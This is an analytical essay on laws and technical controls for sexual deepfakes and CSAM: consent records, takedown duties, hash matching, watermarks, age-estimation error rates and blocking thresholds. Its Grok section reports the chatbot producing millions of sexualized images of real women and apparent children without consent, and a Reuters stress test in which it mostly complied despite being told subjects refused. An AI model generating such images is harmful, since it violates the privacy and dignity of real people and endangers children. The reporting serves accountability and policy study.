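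Since October 2021, Mastercard has required banks that process payments for adult sites to ensure that the sites document the age and identity of everyone who appears in or uploads content. The sites must also obtain consent from the people shown, review content before publishing it, and resolve complaints about illegal or non-consensual content within seven business days. These rules apply in many countries without any legislature's involvement, but free sites funded by advertising can ignore them.

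Britain does not yet require pornography sites to verify performers' age and consent, though the House of Lords voted for such a duty in 2026. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), an amendment from Baroness Bertin would have made it an offense to publish online pornography unless someone had verified that every person in it was an adult and had consented to publication. For new content, age would have had to be checked before filming and again before publication. The maximum sentence would have been two years, and companies that failed to check ages could also have been fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

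Bertin, who had led an independent review of pornography, argues in the UK government's *New laws to crackdown on harmful pornography* that performers face a high risk of exploitation and coercion, so platforms should bear the burden of establishing age and consent. The government agreed that performers needed more protection but replaced her amendment with a review and a power to impose duties later. It wanted time to decide what those duties should be and whether Ofcom or a new regulator should enforce them. In *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026), the law firm Winston Taylor thinks verification duties are unlikely before the end of 2027.

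#### Records for an image with no performer

Section 2257 applies to people who digitally manipulate images of an actual human being, so the maker of a sexually explicit morphed image may need a record for the person in it. A fully synthetic image has no actual person in it, so the maker has no identity document to check.

Any future British duty to verify everyone shown in pornography will face the same problem, because the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* refers to "individuals appearing in pornographic content" without mentioning invented people. If invented people count as individuals, the duty would amount to a ban on realistic synthetic pornography, since no site could verify them. If they don't, which is the more natural reading, sites could publish synthetic pornography without records, and anyone with footage of a real woman would have a reason to label it AI-generated. Regulations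 based on that reading would therefore need to require evidence that a supposedly invented person is invented.

A record of how the user made the image could serve as evidence of whether they started from a real person. It would include the prompt, any uploaded pictures, the model, and any photographs used to adapt the model to a particular face. The record would also help an honest American defendant who has to prove that nobody used an actual minor to make the image. However, it could not rule out that the model had reproduced a face from its training data.

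One release may not be enough for a morphed image. If someone puts one woman's face on another's body, both women have an interest in the result, and the performer whose body was used may have agreed only to the original film.

### Takedown within 48 hours

Once an image is public, the woman it shows can report that she did not consent to it. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* requires platforms that host users' content to let people report non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes. Platforms must remove the image and its copies within 48 hours, according to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026).

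Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* requires a removal request to include a signature, enough information to find the content, a brief good-faith statement that the content was published without consent, and contact details. The subject's own statement is better evidence about consent than anything the uploader can offer. But the request does not have to include an identity document, so the platform may have to judge from a name and a face whether the requester is the person shown.

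The duty on platforms began in May 2026, a year after the Act became law. The FTC promptly sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. The FTC now asks people to report any platform that misses the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

Britain has chosen the same 48-hour limit for reports of non-consensual intimate images and extended it to search engines. Its law also covers identical copies. The government proposed making senior executives personally liable if their companies disobey Ofcom's decisions about removing such images.

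Takedown helps only with images that someone has found. The National Association of Attorneys General describes a New Jersey lawsuit by a 16-year-old against the developer of ClothOff, a nudification app. She alleges that classmates used the app on photographs of her at 14, and says she can't know how far the images spread. Platforms therefore also need a way to find copies that no one has reported.

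### Hash matching

Services can compare the hash, or digital fingerprint, of each new upload with a list of hashes of known illegal images. Changing a single pixel changes an image's cryptographic hash, so the altered copy no longer matches. Perceptual hashing, which Microsoft's PhotoDNA uses, tolerates small changes such as resizing but produces slightly more false positives.

Matching can also stop an image before generation. In 2024, Google used it to find and report more than 600 instances of apparent CSAM that users had uploaded to its generative AI products as prompts. But neither type of hash can recognize a newly generated image, because nobody has listed it yet. A perceptual hash finds only copies of a listed picture, so ten different fakes of the same woman need ten entries.

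Consent complicates matching further. A hash list for CSAM is simple to apply because possessing the material is an offense, whoever posts it, but whether an intimate image of an adult is illegal depends on consent. According to the British government's memorandum, internet service providers don't consider themselves competent to decide whether someone has shared such an image illegally, and they believe net neutrality law restricts them from blocking it.

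Ministers must designate a specialist body to tell internet companies which images it has verified as non-consensual. They intend to choose the Revenge Porn Helpline, which already does this work. They can later create a full register and, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, require companies to share hashes with it. Companies could then match files without judging consent themselves.

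This is a good division of labor, but it works better for deepfakes their subjects never wanted, which are unlawful wherever someone shares them, than for films that performers sell themselves. A film that a performer sells on her own page is lawful there but may be unlawful on a site that copied it, and both files have the same hash. The register would need to record where she allows the film, or it could block her own sales.

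Services in Britain are already under pressure to use hash matching. In May, Ofcom announced that it was adding the technique to its codes on illegal content, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital regulation* (2026). On September 9, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

### Provenance marks

Provenance marks record where an image came from. OpenAI adds two kinds to pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5. One is C2PA metadata, a signed, machine-readable record in a standard format that is attached to the file. The other is SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, which is embedded in the image itself. Sora 2 put a visible moving watermark on downloaded videos.

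Metadata can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or a website re-encodes the file, so OpenAI added a watermark. A picture with neither may still be AI-generated, because many generators don't mark their output. OpenAI acknowledges that there is "no single solution to provenance."

Even a perfect mark would identify only the tool used. If the 40-year-old woman and her colleague used the same generator, their pictures could carry the same marks. A mark also would not show that the person pictured is invented, since an edited photograph of a real woman can carry one too.

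Marks could still help analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation avoid mistaking a synthetic image for a photograph, and help police identify which company to ask for the prompt and any uploads. Those records might show whose photograph the user started with.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

xAI's chatbot Grok has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter a picture. In late December 2025, after X introduced a one-click editing feature, users began asking Grok to undress people in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that users asked it to remove the clothes of women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly.

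Interest surged on December 31, when Elon Musk, who controlled both xAI and X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From that day to January 8, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Some of the women in the sexualized images were celebrities, and others seemed to be ordinary users. After a sexualized image of one woman had been made public, she wrote under it on January 5, "I didn't give you my permission."

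The American takedown duty had not yet taken effect, and it would have been a poor remedy. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 190 sexualized images a minute over 11 days. At that rate, Grok would have produced about 547,000 more in the 48 hours a platform has to act on one request.

#### What X and xAI changed

xAI first described the problem as an "isolated" lapse that it was urgently fixing, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). On January 8, X restricted image generation by the public account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but a payment identifies the customer and reveals nothing about the woman in the photograph.

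The following week, X announced that nobody could use the account to create "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis." This was a better rule, because X could apply it without knowing whether anyone had consented. But Conger and colleagues found that although Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, it still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, which the rule did not name. The restriction also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

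#### Reuters' test

Nine Reuters reporters then tested whether Grok would act on an explicit statement that the subject had not consented. They published the results on February 3, 2026, in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes the test's design and reports the counts.

The six men and three women, based in the United States and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to put the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and made up stories that the subjects were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented.

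| Test period | Prompts | Sexualized images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful prompts in the first batch, the reporters had also warned Grok that the subject was especially vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that they would use the pictures to degrade the person. When prompts failed, Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In the others, it gave no answer, returned a generic error, or generated pictures of someone else.

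The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement. With so few prompts, the difference could be chance, and the two batches may not have been equally difficult. xAI repeatedly replied to Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies," and neither X nor xAI said whether it had changed anything between the two batches.

The reporters presumably had each other's permission, so the stories of refusal were false. The test is still valid because Grok could not detect this. A user's statement that the person pictured refused consent is the only kind of user statement about consent that a provider can sensibly rely on, and Grok usually produced the image anyway. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all declined identical or nearly identical prompts, so the technology of the time could do better.

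The Reuters test doesn't show how often Grok broke the law. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex, which American law on intimate deepfakes mainly covers, and they chose prompts to find failures rather than to represent ordinary use.

#### Official responses

Several countries banned Grok, and governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened inquiries. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) began a formal investigation on January 12. Three days later, it called X's restrictions "a welcome development" but kept the case open. On February 3, Ofcom (2026) explained the limits of the Online Safety Act for AI chatbots. Parliament has since given ministers power to extend the Act to more chatbots.

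The case was still open in October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed a separate weakness in how it kept pornography from children. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 and had not finished by December 3. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that EU law already required X to assess the risk. X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok in any of them, and in one it had rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item." This is a fair criticism of relying on new bans alone, because a company that leaves its image generator out of its risk assessment has not seriously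 considered whether the generator needs a consent check.

In the United States, 35 attorneys general told xAI to remove the images, suspend the users who made them, and ensure that its safeguards did more than put the feature behind a paywall. Techdirt reported that by July, police had arrested several people accused of using Grok to produce CSAM, in some cases after X reported them. People had also sued xAI over the images, and xAI had sued a user. The same month, xAI asked a court to block Minnesota's law against nudification technology. Mike Masnick argues on Techdirt that xAI's First Amendment argument is probably right because the law is so broad, whatever xAI's own conduct.

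### The estimates of 3 million and 23,000 images

The most widely repeated figures about the episode come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images, including some 23,000 of children. The center used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly between December 29 and January 8, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026).

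The center's table, reprinted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, gives 12,995 sexualized images in the sample, or 65%, which scales up to 3,002,712. The sample also contained 101 sexualized images of people who were likely children, or about 0.5%, which scales up to just over 23,000.

The larger figure, three million, has a sampling error of only about 30,000 images either way. The definition of "sexualized" affects it far more. The center counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. An ordinary picture of a woman in a swimsuit could therefore qualify. The center also sampled from all of Grok's public images without checking whether each one showed a real person or whether she had agreed, so the estimate covers sexualized images in general,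 whether or not they were consensual.

Conger and colleagues made a separate, more cautious estimate that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualized images of women. They used two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The two studies covered different dates and subjects, so the gap between their estimates doesn't mean that either is wrong. Both leave out what users made privately in Grok's app.

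#### The count of apparent children

The figure of 23,000 is an estimate based on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age could widen it. If one in 250 of the sexualized adults had been mistaken for a child, about half of the 101 images would show adults.

But the error can't have been much larger than that. OpenAI's classifier for the first Sora misclassified one in 38 realistic adults as children. The same rate here would have produced about 340 false positives, more than three times the entire count. The center's method must have been less likely to classify someone as a child, so it may also have missed teenagers who look older.

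AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports a higher share of apparent minors but measures something different. It used Google's Gemini to classify more than 20,000 Grok images, 2% of which were classified as showing people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and is a share of all the images, sexual or not.

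The center's statement, quoted in a news report on LexisNexis, referred to 23,000 images "that appear to depict children." Later writers dropped the words "appear to." In August 2026, an article from the National Association of Attorneys General described approximately 23,000 images depicting children "that constituted child sexual abuse material" (CSAM). In December, Vergnolle wrote that Grok had generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, which also turned a central estimate into a minimum.

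The attorneys general presented a statistical estimate of apparent age as a legal finding. The center had not established anyone's actual age or identity, and its definition of "sexualized" included swimwear. The federal ban on morphed images applies only if an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Some of the 101 images may well meet that definition, and more might count as indecent under English law. Counting them would require examining each image under a particular country's law and, where that law requires it, identifying the child.

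## Who bears the cost of errors

An error rate measures how often a filter is wrong, but not who is harmed by its mistakes. A filter that wrongly refuses 2% of adults might refuse the same people every time or different ones. Each kind of rule also requires someone to prove that the filter is wrong.

| Rule | Who loses lawful images | Who is left unprotected | Who must supply proof |
|---|---|---|---|
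| Appearance-based | Adults who look young, or whom software takes for young | Minors who look like adults | Often nobody can, because proof of actual age doesn't count |
| Fact-based | People without documents, or unwilling to hand them over | People who never learn that an image of them exists | The person shown, or whoever publishes the image |
| Presentation-based | Adults who play or write about younger characters | Minors in images whose makers leave out or falsify the age | The person whose words look suspicious |

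The second column covers more than false positives. Under an apparent-age rule, a 23-year-old who looks 16 has her picture blocked even when the filter applies the rule correctly.

### Adults with Down syndrome

Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, tested two commercial tools, Amazon's Rekognition and one from Clarifai. They used 200 photographs of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it. They knew the subject's age in 130 of the first 200 and in all of the second. For people in their twenties, the tools gave an age range below 20 this often:

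| Tool | People with Down syndrome | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | 17 of 51 (33%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Rekognition | 15 of 51 (29%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |

Clarifai made some extreme errors, classifying three of the 51 and two people in their thirties as between 3 and 9 years old.

The samples are small, and the difference for Rekognition alone could be chance. The tools' range of 10 to 19 also includes 18- and 19-year-olds, so some of these people might have passed a filter set at 18. The comparison photographs showed celebrities, whose makeup and cosmetic surgery may make them look younger, but that would tend to narrow the gap. The study first appeared at a 2023 conference, and newer versions of the tools may do better.

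A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the problem. Clarifai's age range was correct for 48% of people with Down syndrome and 49% of the others. Rekognition was more accurate for people with Down syndrome, at 52% against 45%. The comparison group included many older people, and estimating a 65-year-old's age as 55 counts as much as any other error in the accuracy figure but does no harm in a filter for minors.

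OpenAI's 2025 bar on editing photographs of apparent children could have stopped a 27-year-old woman with Down syndrome from removing a stranger from a vacation photograph of herself. If a classifier had labeled her a teenager, the edit would have been blocked, and giving her age in the prompt would probably not have helped.

If strangers take an adult woman for a teenager, an accurate classifier of apparent age would too, so better software might not help her. Rondina and colleagues compared software estimates of age with actual ages, so their results can't separate software errors from the effect of looking young.

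The same reasoning applies to short or slight adults, but there is little evidence on how often filters block them. NIST's main tests use portraits of the face, which reveal almost nothing about build. Athar and colleagues note that some newer estimators also use the body. Courts may also consider it, for example under Louisiana's bill.

### Equal average error, unequal refusals

Suppose a filter blocks pictures of anyone it estimates to be under 18. It screens pictures of 20-year-olds from two groups, and every estimate is off by three years.

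| Group | Estimated to be 23 | Estimated to be 17 | Average error | Wrongly blocked per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 2% | 3 years | 200 |
| B | 92% | 8% | 3 years | 800 |

The average error is identical, but adults in group B lose four times as many pictures.

Suppose that group B accounts for one request in ten. Of 10,000 requests, the filter wrongly blocks 180 from group A and 80 from group B. The overall false-positive rate is only 2.6%, but almost a third of the wrongly blocked requests come from group B.

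The classifier for the first Sora also flagged 2.6% of realistic adults. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that age models may "systematically underestimate the age of individuals from certain racial groups," but it didn't publish separate results for any group. The error rate could therefore differ between groups as much as it does in this example, or not at all.

It also matters whether the errors fall on the same people. If the filter makes mistakes at random, most people in group B will occasionally lose a picture and can try again. If it consistently underestimates the age of certain faces, 8% of the group can't use the service and the other 92% never notice a problem. Real errors are probably a mixture of the two, as in NIST's test on one person's daily self-portraits.

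If the software consistently guesses group B too young, the provider could add a few years to each estimate for that group, but it would first have to know who belongs to it. It could ask users about their ethnicity or disabilities, or try to infer these from their faces. Guest and colleagues point out that facial images can reveal ethnic origin and health conditions, which European data protection law treats as sensitive. Making the filter fairer could therefore require more intrusive processing than the filter itself.

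### When software guesses too old

When software overestimates age, the error harms children whom the filter should have protected. NIST's tests give better evidence of this error than of adults being wrongly blocked, because they measure how often software mistakes a teenager for someone aged 25 or over.

In the August 2025 edition of the report by Hanaoka and colleagues, 30 of 33 programs made this mistake more often with girls aged 14 to 17 than with boys. One Dermalog program did so for 16.7% of girls and 3.4% of boys. Among 17-year-olds, the rates also varied widely by region of birth:

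| Program | Group missed most often | Group missed least often |
|---|---|---|
| Innovatrics 001 | West African girls, 22% | East European boys, 0% |
| Dermalog 001 | East European girls, 31% | East European boys, 4% |
| Neurotechnology 000 | West African boys, 84% | East European boys, 6% |

The Innovatrics program was among the most accurate overall, with an average error of 2.3 years for 18- to 24-year-olds in the same kind of photograph. The group at greatest risk also depends on the software. Dermalog missed 7% of West African girls, so a company that switched from Innovatrics to Dermalog would have protected them better but East European girls much worse.

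These figures are minimums for a filter set at 18, since it would also pass anyone whose estimated age is 25 or over. If someone uploaded photographs of 17-year-old West African girls to make sexual images of them, an age check using the Innovatrics program would miss at least 22 in every 100. The provider's filter for sexual content might still stop the request, but those girls would lose the extra protection meant for minors.

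Biometric Update reports that demographic disparities were falling among the newest programs in NIST's results of May 15, 2026. In February, the lowest average error any program had achieved was 2.5 years for West African men and 2.9 years for West African women, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

Girls were missed more often than boys, but one program wrongly stopped men more often than women. The program, from Entrust and new in the May results, judged 12.8% of men and 6.0% of women to be below the required age. The two findings come from different programs but are compatible, because software that tends to overestimate the ages of women and girls would miss more girls and stop fewer women. Athar and colleagues also found larger average errors for female subjects (3.10 years, against 2.79 for males), with the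 biggest gaps between the ages of 15 and 20, where they are most likely to affect a limit of 18.

Many groups are missing from these comparisons. NIST (2026) lists regions in Africa, Asia and eastern Europe but none in the Americas, so the regional results can't show how well the software works for Black or Indigenous people born in the United States. Only 26 of the 192,096 people in the Aadhaar test were recorded as transgender, far too few to measure an error rate reliably.

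### Why requests for women may fail more often

Content filters usually check for sexual content as well as age. In February 2023, Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann reported in the Guardian that image-analysis tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon rated photographs of women in everyday situations as more sexually suggestive than comparable photographs of men. In one test, Microsoft's score for a picture of a bare-chested Mauro rose from 22% to 97% when he put on a bra. This was a journalistic investigation of tools that are now several years old, so it doesn't establish an error rate for current filters. But the bra test is good evidence that the tool was reacting to a sign of femininity, because the man and his pose stayed the same.

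Online images and videos also tend to show women as younger than men across occupations and social roles. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found this pattern in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. It found the same association in nine language models, and the résumés ChatGPT wrote presented women as younger and less experienced. The study didn't test image generators, but they learn from online pictures and may well reproduce the difference.

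A small difference in average apparent age can have a large effect on how many images of each sex a filter blocks. Suppose that users ask for 10,000 pictures of men and 10,000 of women without giving an age. The men in the pictures look 30 on average and the women look 27, and both groups' apparent ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. About 82 of the men and 359 of the women will look under 18. A rule against every image of an apparent minor would therefore block more than four times as many pictures of women as of men, even if the classifier made no mistakes.

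If the rule covers only images that are also sexual, the two biases multiply. Suppose the sexual-content filter flags 5% of the men's pictures and 10% of the women's, regardless of how old the people look. The combined rule would then block about four pictures of men and 36 of women, nine times as many.

The people in these pictures don't exist, so the women who lose out are users, such as an actress who wants concept art for a role or a shop owner who needs a model for her clothes. It would be better to make the generator draw adult women who look like adults than to adjust the age classifier, which would be wrong because the blocked pictures do show people who look under 18. Changing the generator would also help users who never encounter a filter but want an engineer in a picture to look old enough to have a degree.

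### The price of proving a fact

Fact-based rules can spare adults who look young, if they can prove their age. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer et al., 2026), which examines the burden of such proof on users of age-restricted websites, cites an estimate that 11% of American adults have no driver's license or similar photo ID. In a group of 10,000 adults, that is 1,100 people, more than the 800 wrongly blocked in group B above. Strictly requiring photo ID could therefore exclude more adults than a fairly biased classifier, although some could use another document or a credit card.

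Among adults, age classifiers are most likely to misjudge 18- and 19-year-olds, who may also lack photo ID. The same estimate puts the share without photo ID at 60% for people aged 15 to 19, though many of them are minors. Lueks and colleagues add that homeless people, migrants and international visitors often lack the required documents. Alternatives to these documents can help, but people who use them may have to give up more privacy than citizens with a digital ID.

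Age checks also give sites a reason to track people. A site that doesn't recognize returning visitors has to check them again each time, so it has an incentive to require accounts. Someone who used to visit anonymously then leaves a record of what she viewed. A digital wallet can reduce this loss of privacy by proving that its owner is over 18 without revealing her name or date of birth.

A digital identity wallet can show that the person uploading a photograph is an adult, but not that they are the person in it. To accept the 23-year-old's swimwear portrait because of her actual age, a provider would have to compare her face with her identity document. She would have to give a technology company her legal name and a biometric scan to get an advertisement that a woman who looks 30 could get without providing either.

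Performers face a similar problem with the US record-keeping law, because the files link a performer's work to her legal name, which she may want to keep private. A woman who films herself at home is also the producer, so she must state on her work where the records are kept. That can mean publishing her home address unless someone else holds them for her. A competitor who generates an invented performer has nobody to document and avoids these problems.

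### What victims have to do

Takedown laws rely on the person depicted to start the process. To use the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a woman has to find the image, work out which platforms have it, and send each one a signed request. She may have to give her real name to a site that earns money from such images. If someone makes a new fake, she has to start again.

A prosecution places a greater burden on the woman depicted, because the Act's elements of consent, exposure and harm make her private life evidence. Those elements also protect defendants from unfair convictions. The English creation offense doesn't require proof of harm, so a prosecution under it involves less inquiry into her life.

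A takedown system can harm people whose pictures are wrongly removed, as well as victims. A request doesn't require an identity document, so a rival or an angry former partner could falsely claim to be the woman in a performer's own pictures. The Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith and gives the person who posted it no formal way to object. A platform therefore has a strong incentive to remove the pictures, and the performer has to persuade it to restore them.

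Consent rules also do not cover images of invented people, and this gap can harm real people. If a law on sexual images of children applied only to real children, some of the harm would fall on abused children who waited longer for help while investigators searched for children who did not exist.

### Words that sound like childhood

Errors under appearance-based rules fall on people whose words have an innocent meaning that a filter may miss. English speakers often call adult women "girls," so a filter that treats the word as a sign of childhood could refuse a picture of a "girls' night out" but allow one of a "guys' night out." People writing in a second language may be less likely to know which words a filter will flag. Survivors describing their own childhood abuse have to use the ages and roles that a filter is designed to detect.

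When a user leaves out or falsifies a minor's age and these rules fail to protect that minor, the minor can do nothing about it. Dishonest users have already thought about their wording, so honest users have more reason to worry about theirs.

### Is a refused picture a small cost?

The main objection to counting all these harms is that they are trivial compared with what an abused child suffers. An adult who can't make a swimwear picture loses a few minutes or, at worst, some business, whereas a child in a sexual image may suffer for years, and nobody can reliably remove the image once it has spread. If failing to protect one child is a thousand times worse than wrongly refusing one adult, it makes sense to refuse hundreds of adults to protect one child.

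This is a very strong argument for refusing individual requests. If 1% of the realistic images on a service showed children, a filter with the error rates of the first Sora's classifier would wrongly refuse fewer than three images of adults for every image of a child it caught, and few people would think that too many.

As a filter becomes more cautious, it stops more adults for each additional minor it catches. Hanaoka and colleagues calculated the effect of raising the estimated age at which a check for over-18s lets people pass without further proof. With a program from Regula, raising it from 22 to 31 reduced the share of minors passed from 2.1% to 0.1%, after weighting for age, but increased the share of adults stopped from 6.9% to 25.5%. Adults stopped in a shop can still buy beer by showing identification, but someone whose generated picture looks too young has no comparable proof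 to offer.

A provider that refuses a request may also ban the user and report him. An account may hold years of work, and a report can lead to a police investigation. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the pictures as abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. He lost his email, phone number and years of family photographs.

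That case involved photographs of a real child rather than generated images. It shows that a false positive can do far more harm than wasting a few minutes, though not how common such mistakes are. For uploads to Sora, OpenAI described reporting confirmed matches with known abuse material, which are much better evidence than a guess about someone's age.

Excluding a whole group also does substantial harm, even if each refusal is minor. The objection depends on counting refusals as though they fell on different people. If the software always classifies a woman with Down syndrome as a child, she can't edit even ordinary pictures of herself. Many disabled adults already have to fight being treated as children in the rest of their lives.

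The objection is also weaker when the image is wholly invented, because there is no real child in it to protect and any benefit of a ban depends on less certain effects.

Appeals would reduce the harm from these errors only if users could present relevant evidence. The 23-year-old's passport would settle the question under a rule about actual age, but it wouldn't help under a rule about apparent age, because she looks 16.

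## Choosing a rule when the facts are uncertain

A provider deciding whether to edit a 23-year-old's photograph rarely sees a passport showing that she is an adult. A working policy therefore needs a default for cases where a relevant fact is unknown, and it needs to say what evidence can change the result. For example, a policy could treat anyone who looks under 18 as a child unless a document shows otherwise. If the policy says only "Do not sexualize minors", whoever builds the filter has to choose the default and decide what evidence to accept.

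### How sure a provider should be

Let *p* be the probability that an image breaks the rule, given everything the provider knows about it. Let C_fp be the cost of a wrong block (a false positive) and C_fn the cost of a miss (a false negative). If the provider blocks the image, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_fp. If it allows the image, the expected cost is *p* × C_fn. Blocking costs less when

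*p* × C_fn > (1 − *p*) × C_fp,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a wrong block, the threshold for blocking is 1 / (1 + 99), or a 1% chance that the image is prohibited. Blocking 100 images at that threshold would, on average, prevent one miss and cause 99 wrong blocks, which together do as much harm as the miss.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the relative weight a legal standard implies for the two errors. The civil standard of "more likely than not" is a threshold of 50%, which makes sense if both errors are equally bad. If "beyond reasonable doubt" means 95% certainty, it implies that a wrongful conviction is 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

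The right threshold therefore depends on the action the provider is considering. Suppose that wrongly reporting a user to the authorities is 33 times as bad as wrongly refusing a picture, and that failing to report a real offense is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The threshold for reporting is 33 / (33 + 99), or 25%. A provider could sensibly refuse to make an image that has a 5% chance of breaking the rule, but not report the user who asked for it.

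British regulation contains a version of this reasoning without the numbers. The *Draft amendments to Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*, from May 2026, cover services that match uploads against known intimate images. The draft's factors include how severe the harm is to the people depicted and how a wrong decision would affect the user who shared the image.

#### Limits of the formula

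People disagree about how much worse a miss is than a wrong block. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold for blocking is 10%, and if it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. Better measurement can't fully resolve this disagreement because it is partly about values, such as how bad it is to let through a picture of a child who doesn't exist.

Mistakes also affect a company differently from everyone else. It loses little by refusing one picture, but failing to block a prohibited one can bring a fine or a scandal. Ofcom's *New priority offences* (2026) page shows that on October 26 the regulator opened investigations into two adult services over non-consensual intimate images. A company that minimizes its own losses will probably block more than it would if it also bore its users' losses.

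A classifier's score may also differ from the chance that an image breaks the rule on a particular service. If developers train a classifier on equal numbers of images of children and adults, and its scores are accurate for that mixture, a score of 0.5 means that the picture is equally typical of both groups. On a service where 1% of images show children, a picture with that score has a 1% chance of showing one, so 0.5 is the correct cutoff for a provider that wants to block pictures at or above that chance. A cutoff of 0.01 would block pictures with as little as about one chance in 9,800 of showing a child.

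The formula also adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. One hundred refusals count the same whether 100 people are each refused once or one woman is refused 100 times because the software always misjudges her age.

Finally, policy writers can't use the formula to choose between an appearance-based rule and a fact-based one, because *p* means something different under each. For an invented woman who looks 16, the chance that her actual age is under 18 is zero, since she has no actual age, but the chance that viewers would take her for a minor may be 90%. Policy writers have to decide which probability matters before they use the formula.

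### Ofcom's standard for age and consent

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a service must treat content as illegal when it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that someone committed an offense by posting or possessing it, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defense. Ofcom says this threshold is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt and does not define it as a percentage. The service's decision has no criminal consequences for the user by itself, but the Act requires services to report child sexual exploitation and abuse to the National Crime Agency.

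Woods criticized an earlier draft of the guidance in *Ofcom's Illegal Content Judgements Guidance*, arguing that the standard of proof should be civil because the Act regulates companies and does not try users. She also objected that Ofcom focused on identifying criminal conduct rather than content associated with an offense. The June 2026 version still asked services to consider the poster's state of mind and possible defenses, but let them infer both from limited evidence.

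For age, that version started with appearance and then ranked other evidence. In difficult cases, a complaint in which the subject said she was under 18 was enough to treat her as a child. A complaint from someone else was also enough, unless an age check indicated that she was an adult or she had said she was one. An account that gave her age as under 18 also counted, unless she had used the service for more than 18 years.

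Ofcom gave less weight to a subject's claim to be an adult. The claim could override another user's report, but Ofcom did not say that it could override a youthful appearance, which only "hard evidence" of her age could outweigh. Ofcom did not define "hard evidence", but a reliable identity check would presumably qualify, and the 23-year-old's statement alone probably would not.

Services had to look for signs that the subject had not consented to sharing the picture, such as an abusive caption or a claim that the picture came from a hack. If a user reported that someone had posted the image without consent, and there was no evidence to the contrary, the service could infer both that the subject had not consented and that the poster did not reasonably believe she had. Services also took down later reposts unless there was evidence that the original poster had taken appropriate steps to get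 her consent.

One report could therefore remove a lawful picture. Ofcom warned services about malicious reports, which it considered especially likely against influencers and commercial competitors.

#### The 2026 revisions

Ofcom replaced this guidance twice in 2026. The June revision, which dealt mainly with new priority offenses on self-harm and cyberflashing, applied until November 16 (Ofcom, *Online safety regulatory documents and guidance*). In 2025, Ofcom had also consulted on changes to the chapter about images of children, including how to treat generative AI and how to infer age (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications opened consultation on proposed amendments to Chapter 4*).

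The November revision came with stricter rules. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the new guidance lets platforms judge a whole encrypted group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that a British police report supports. Ofcom acknowledged that this could interfere significantly with privacy. This default applies to people as well as pictures, since a member could lose access because of the group's description without having shared anything illegal.

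The accompanying rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Large platforms would have to look for previously unidentified CSAM, but only in publicly shared content. Unlike hash matching, this requires a new judgment about age each time.

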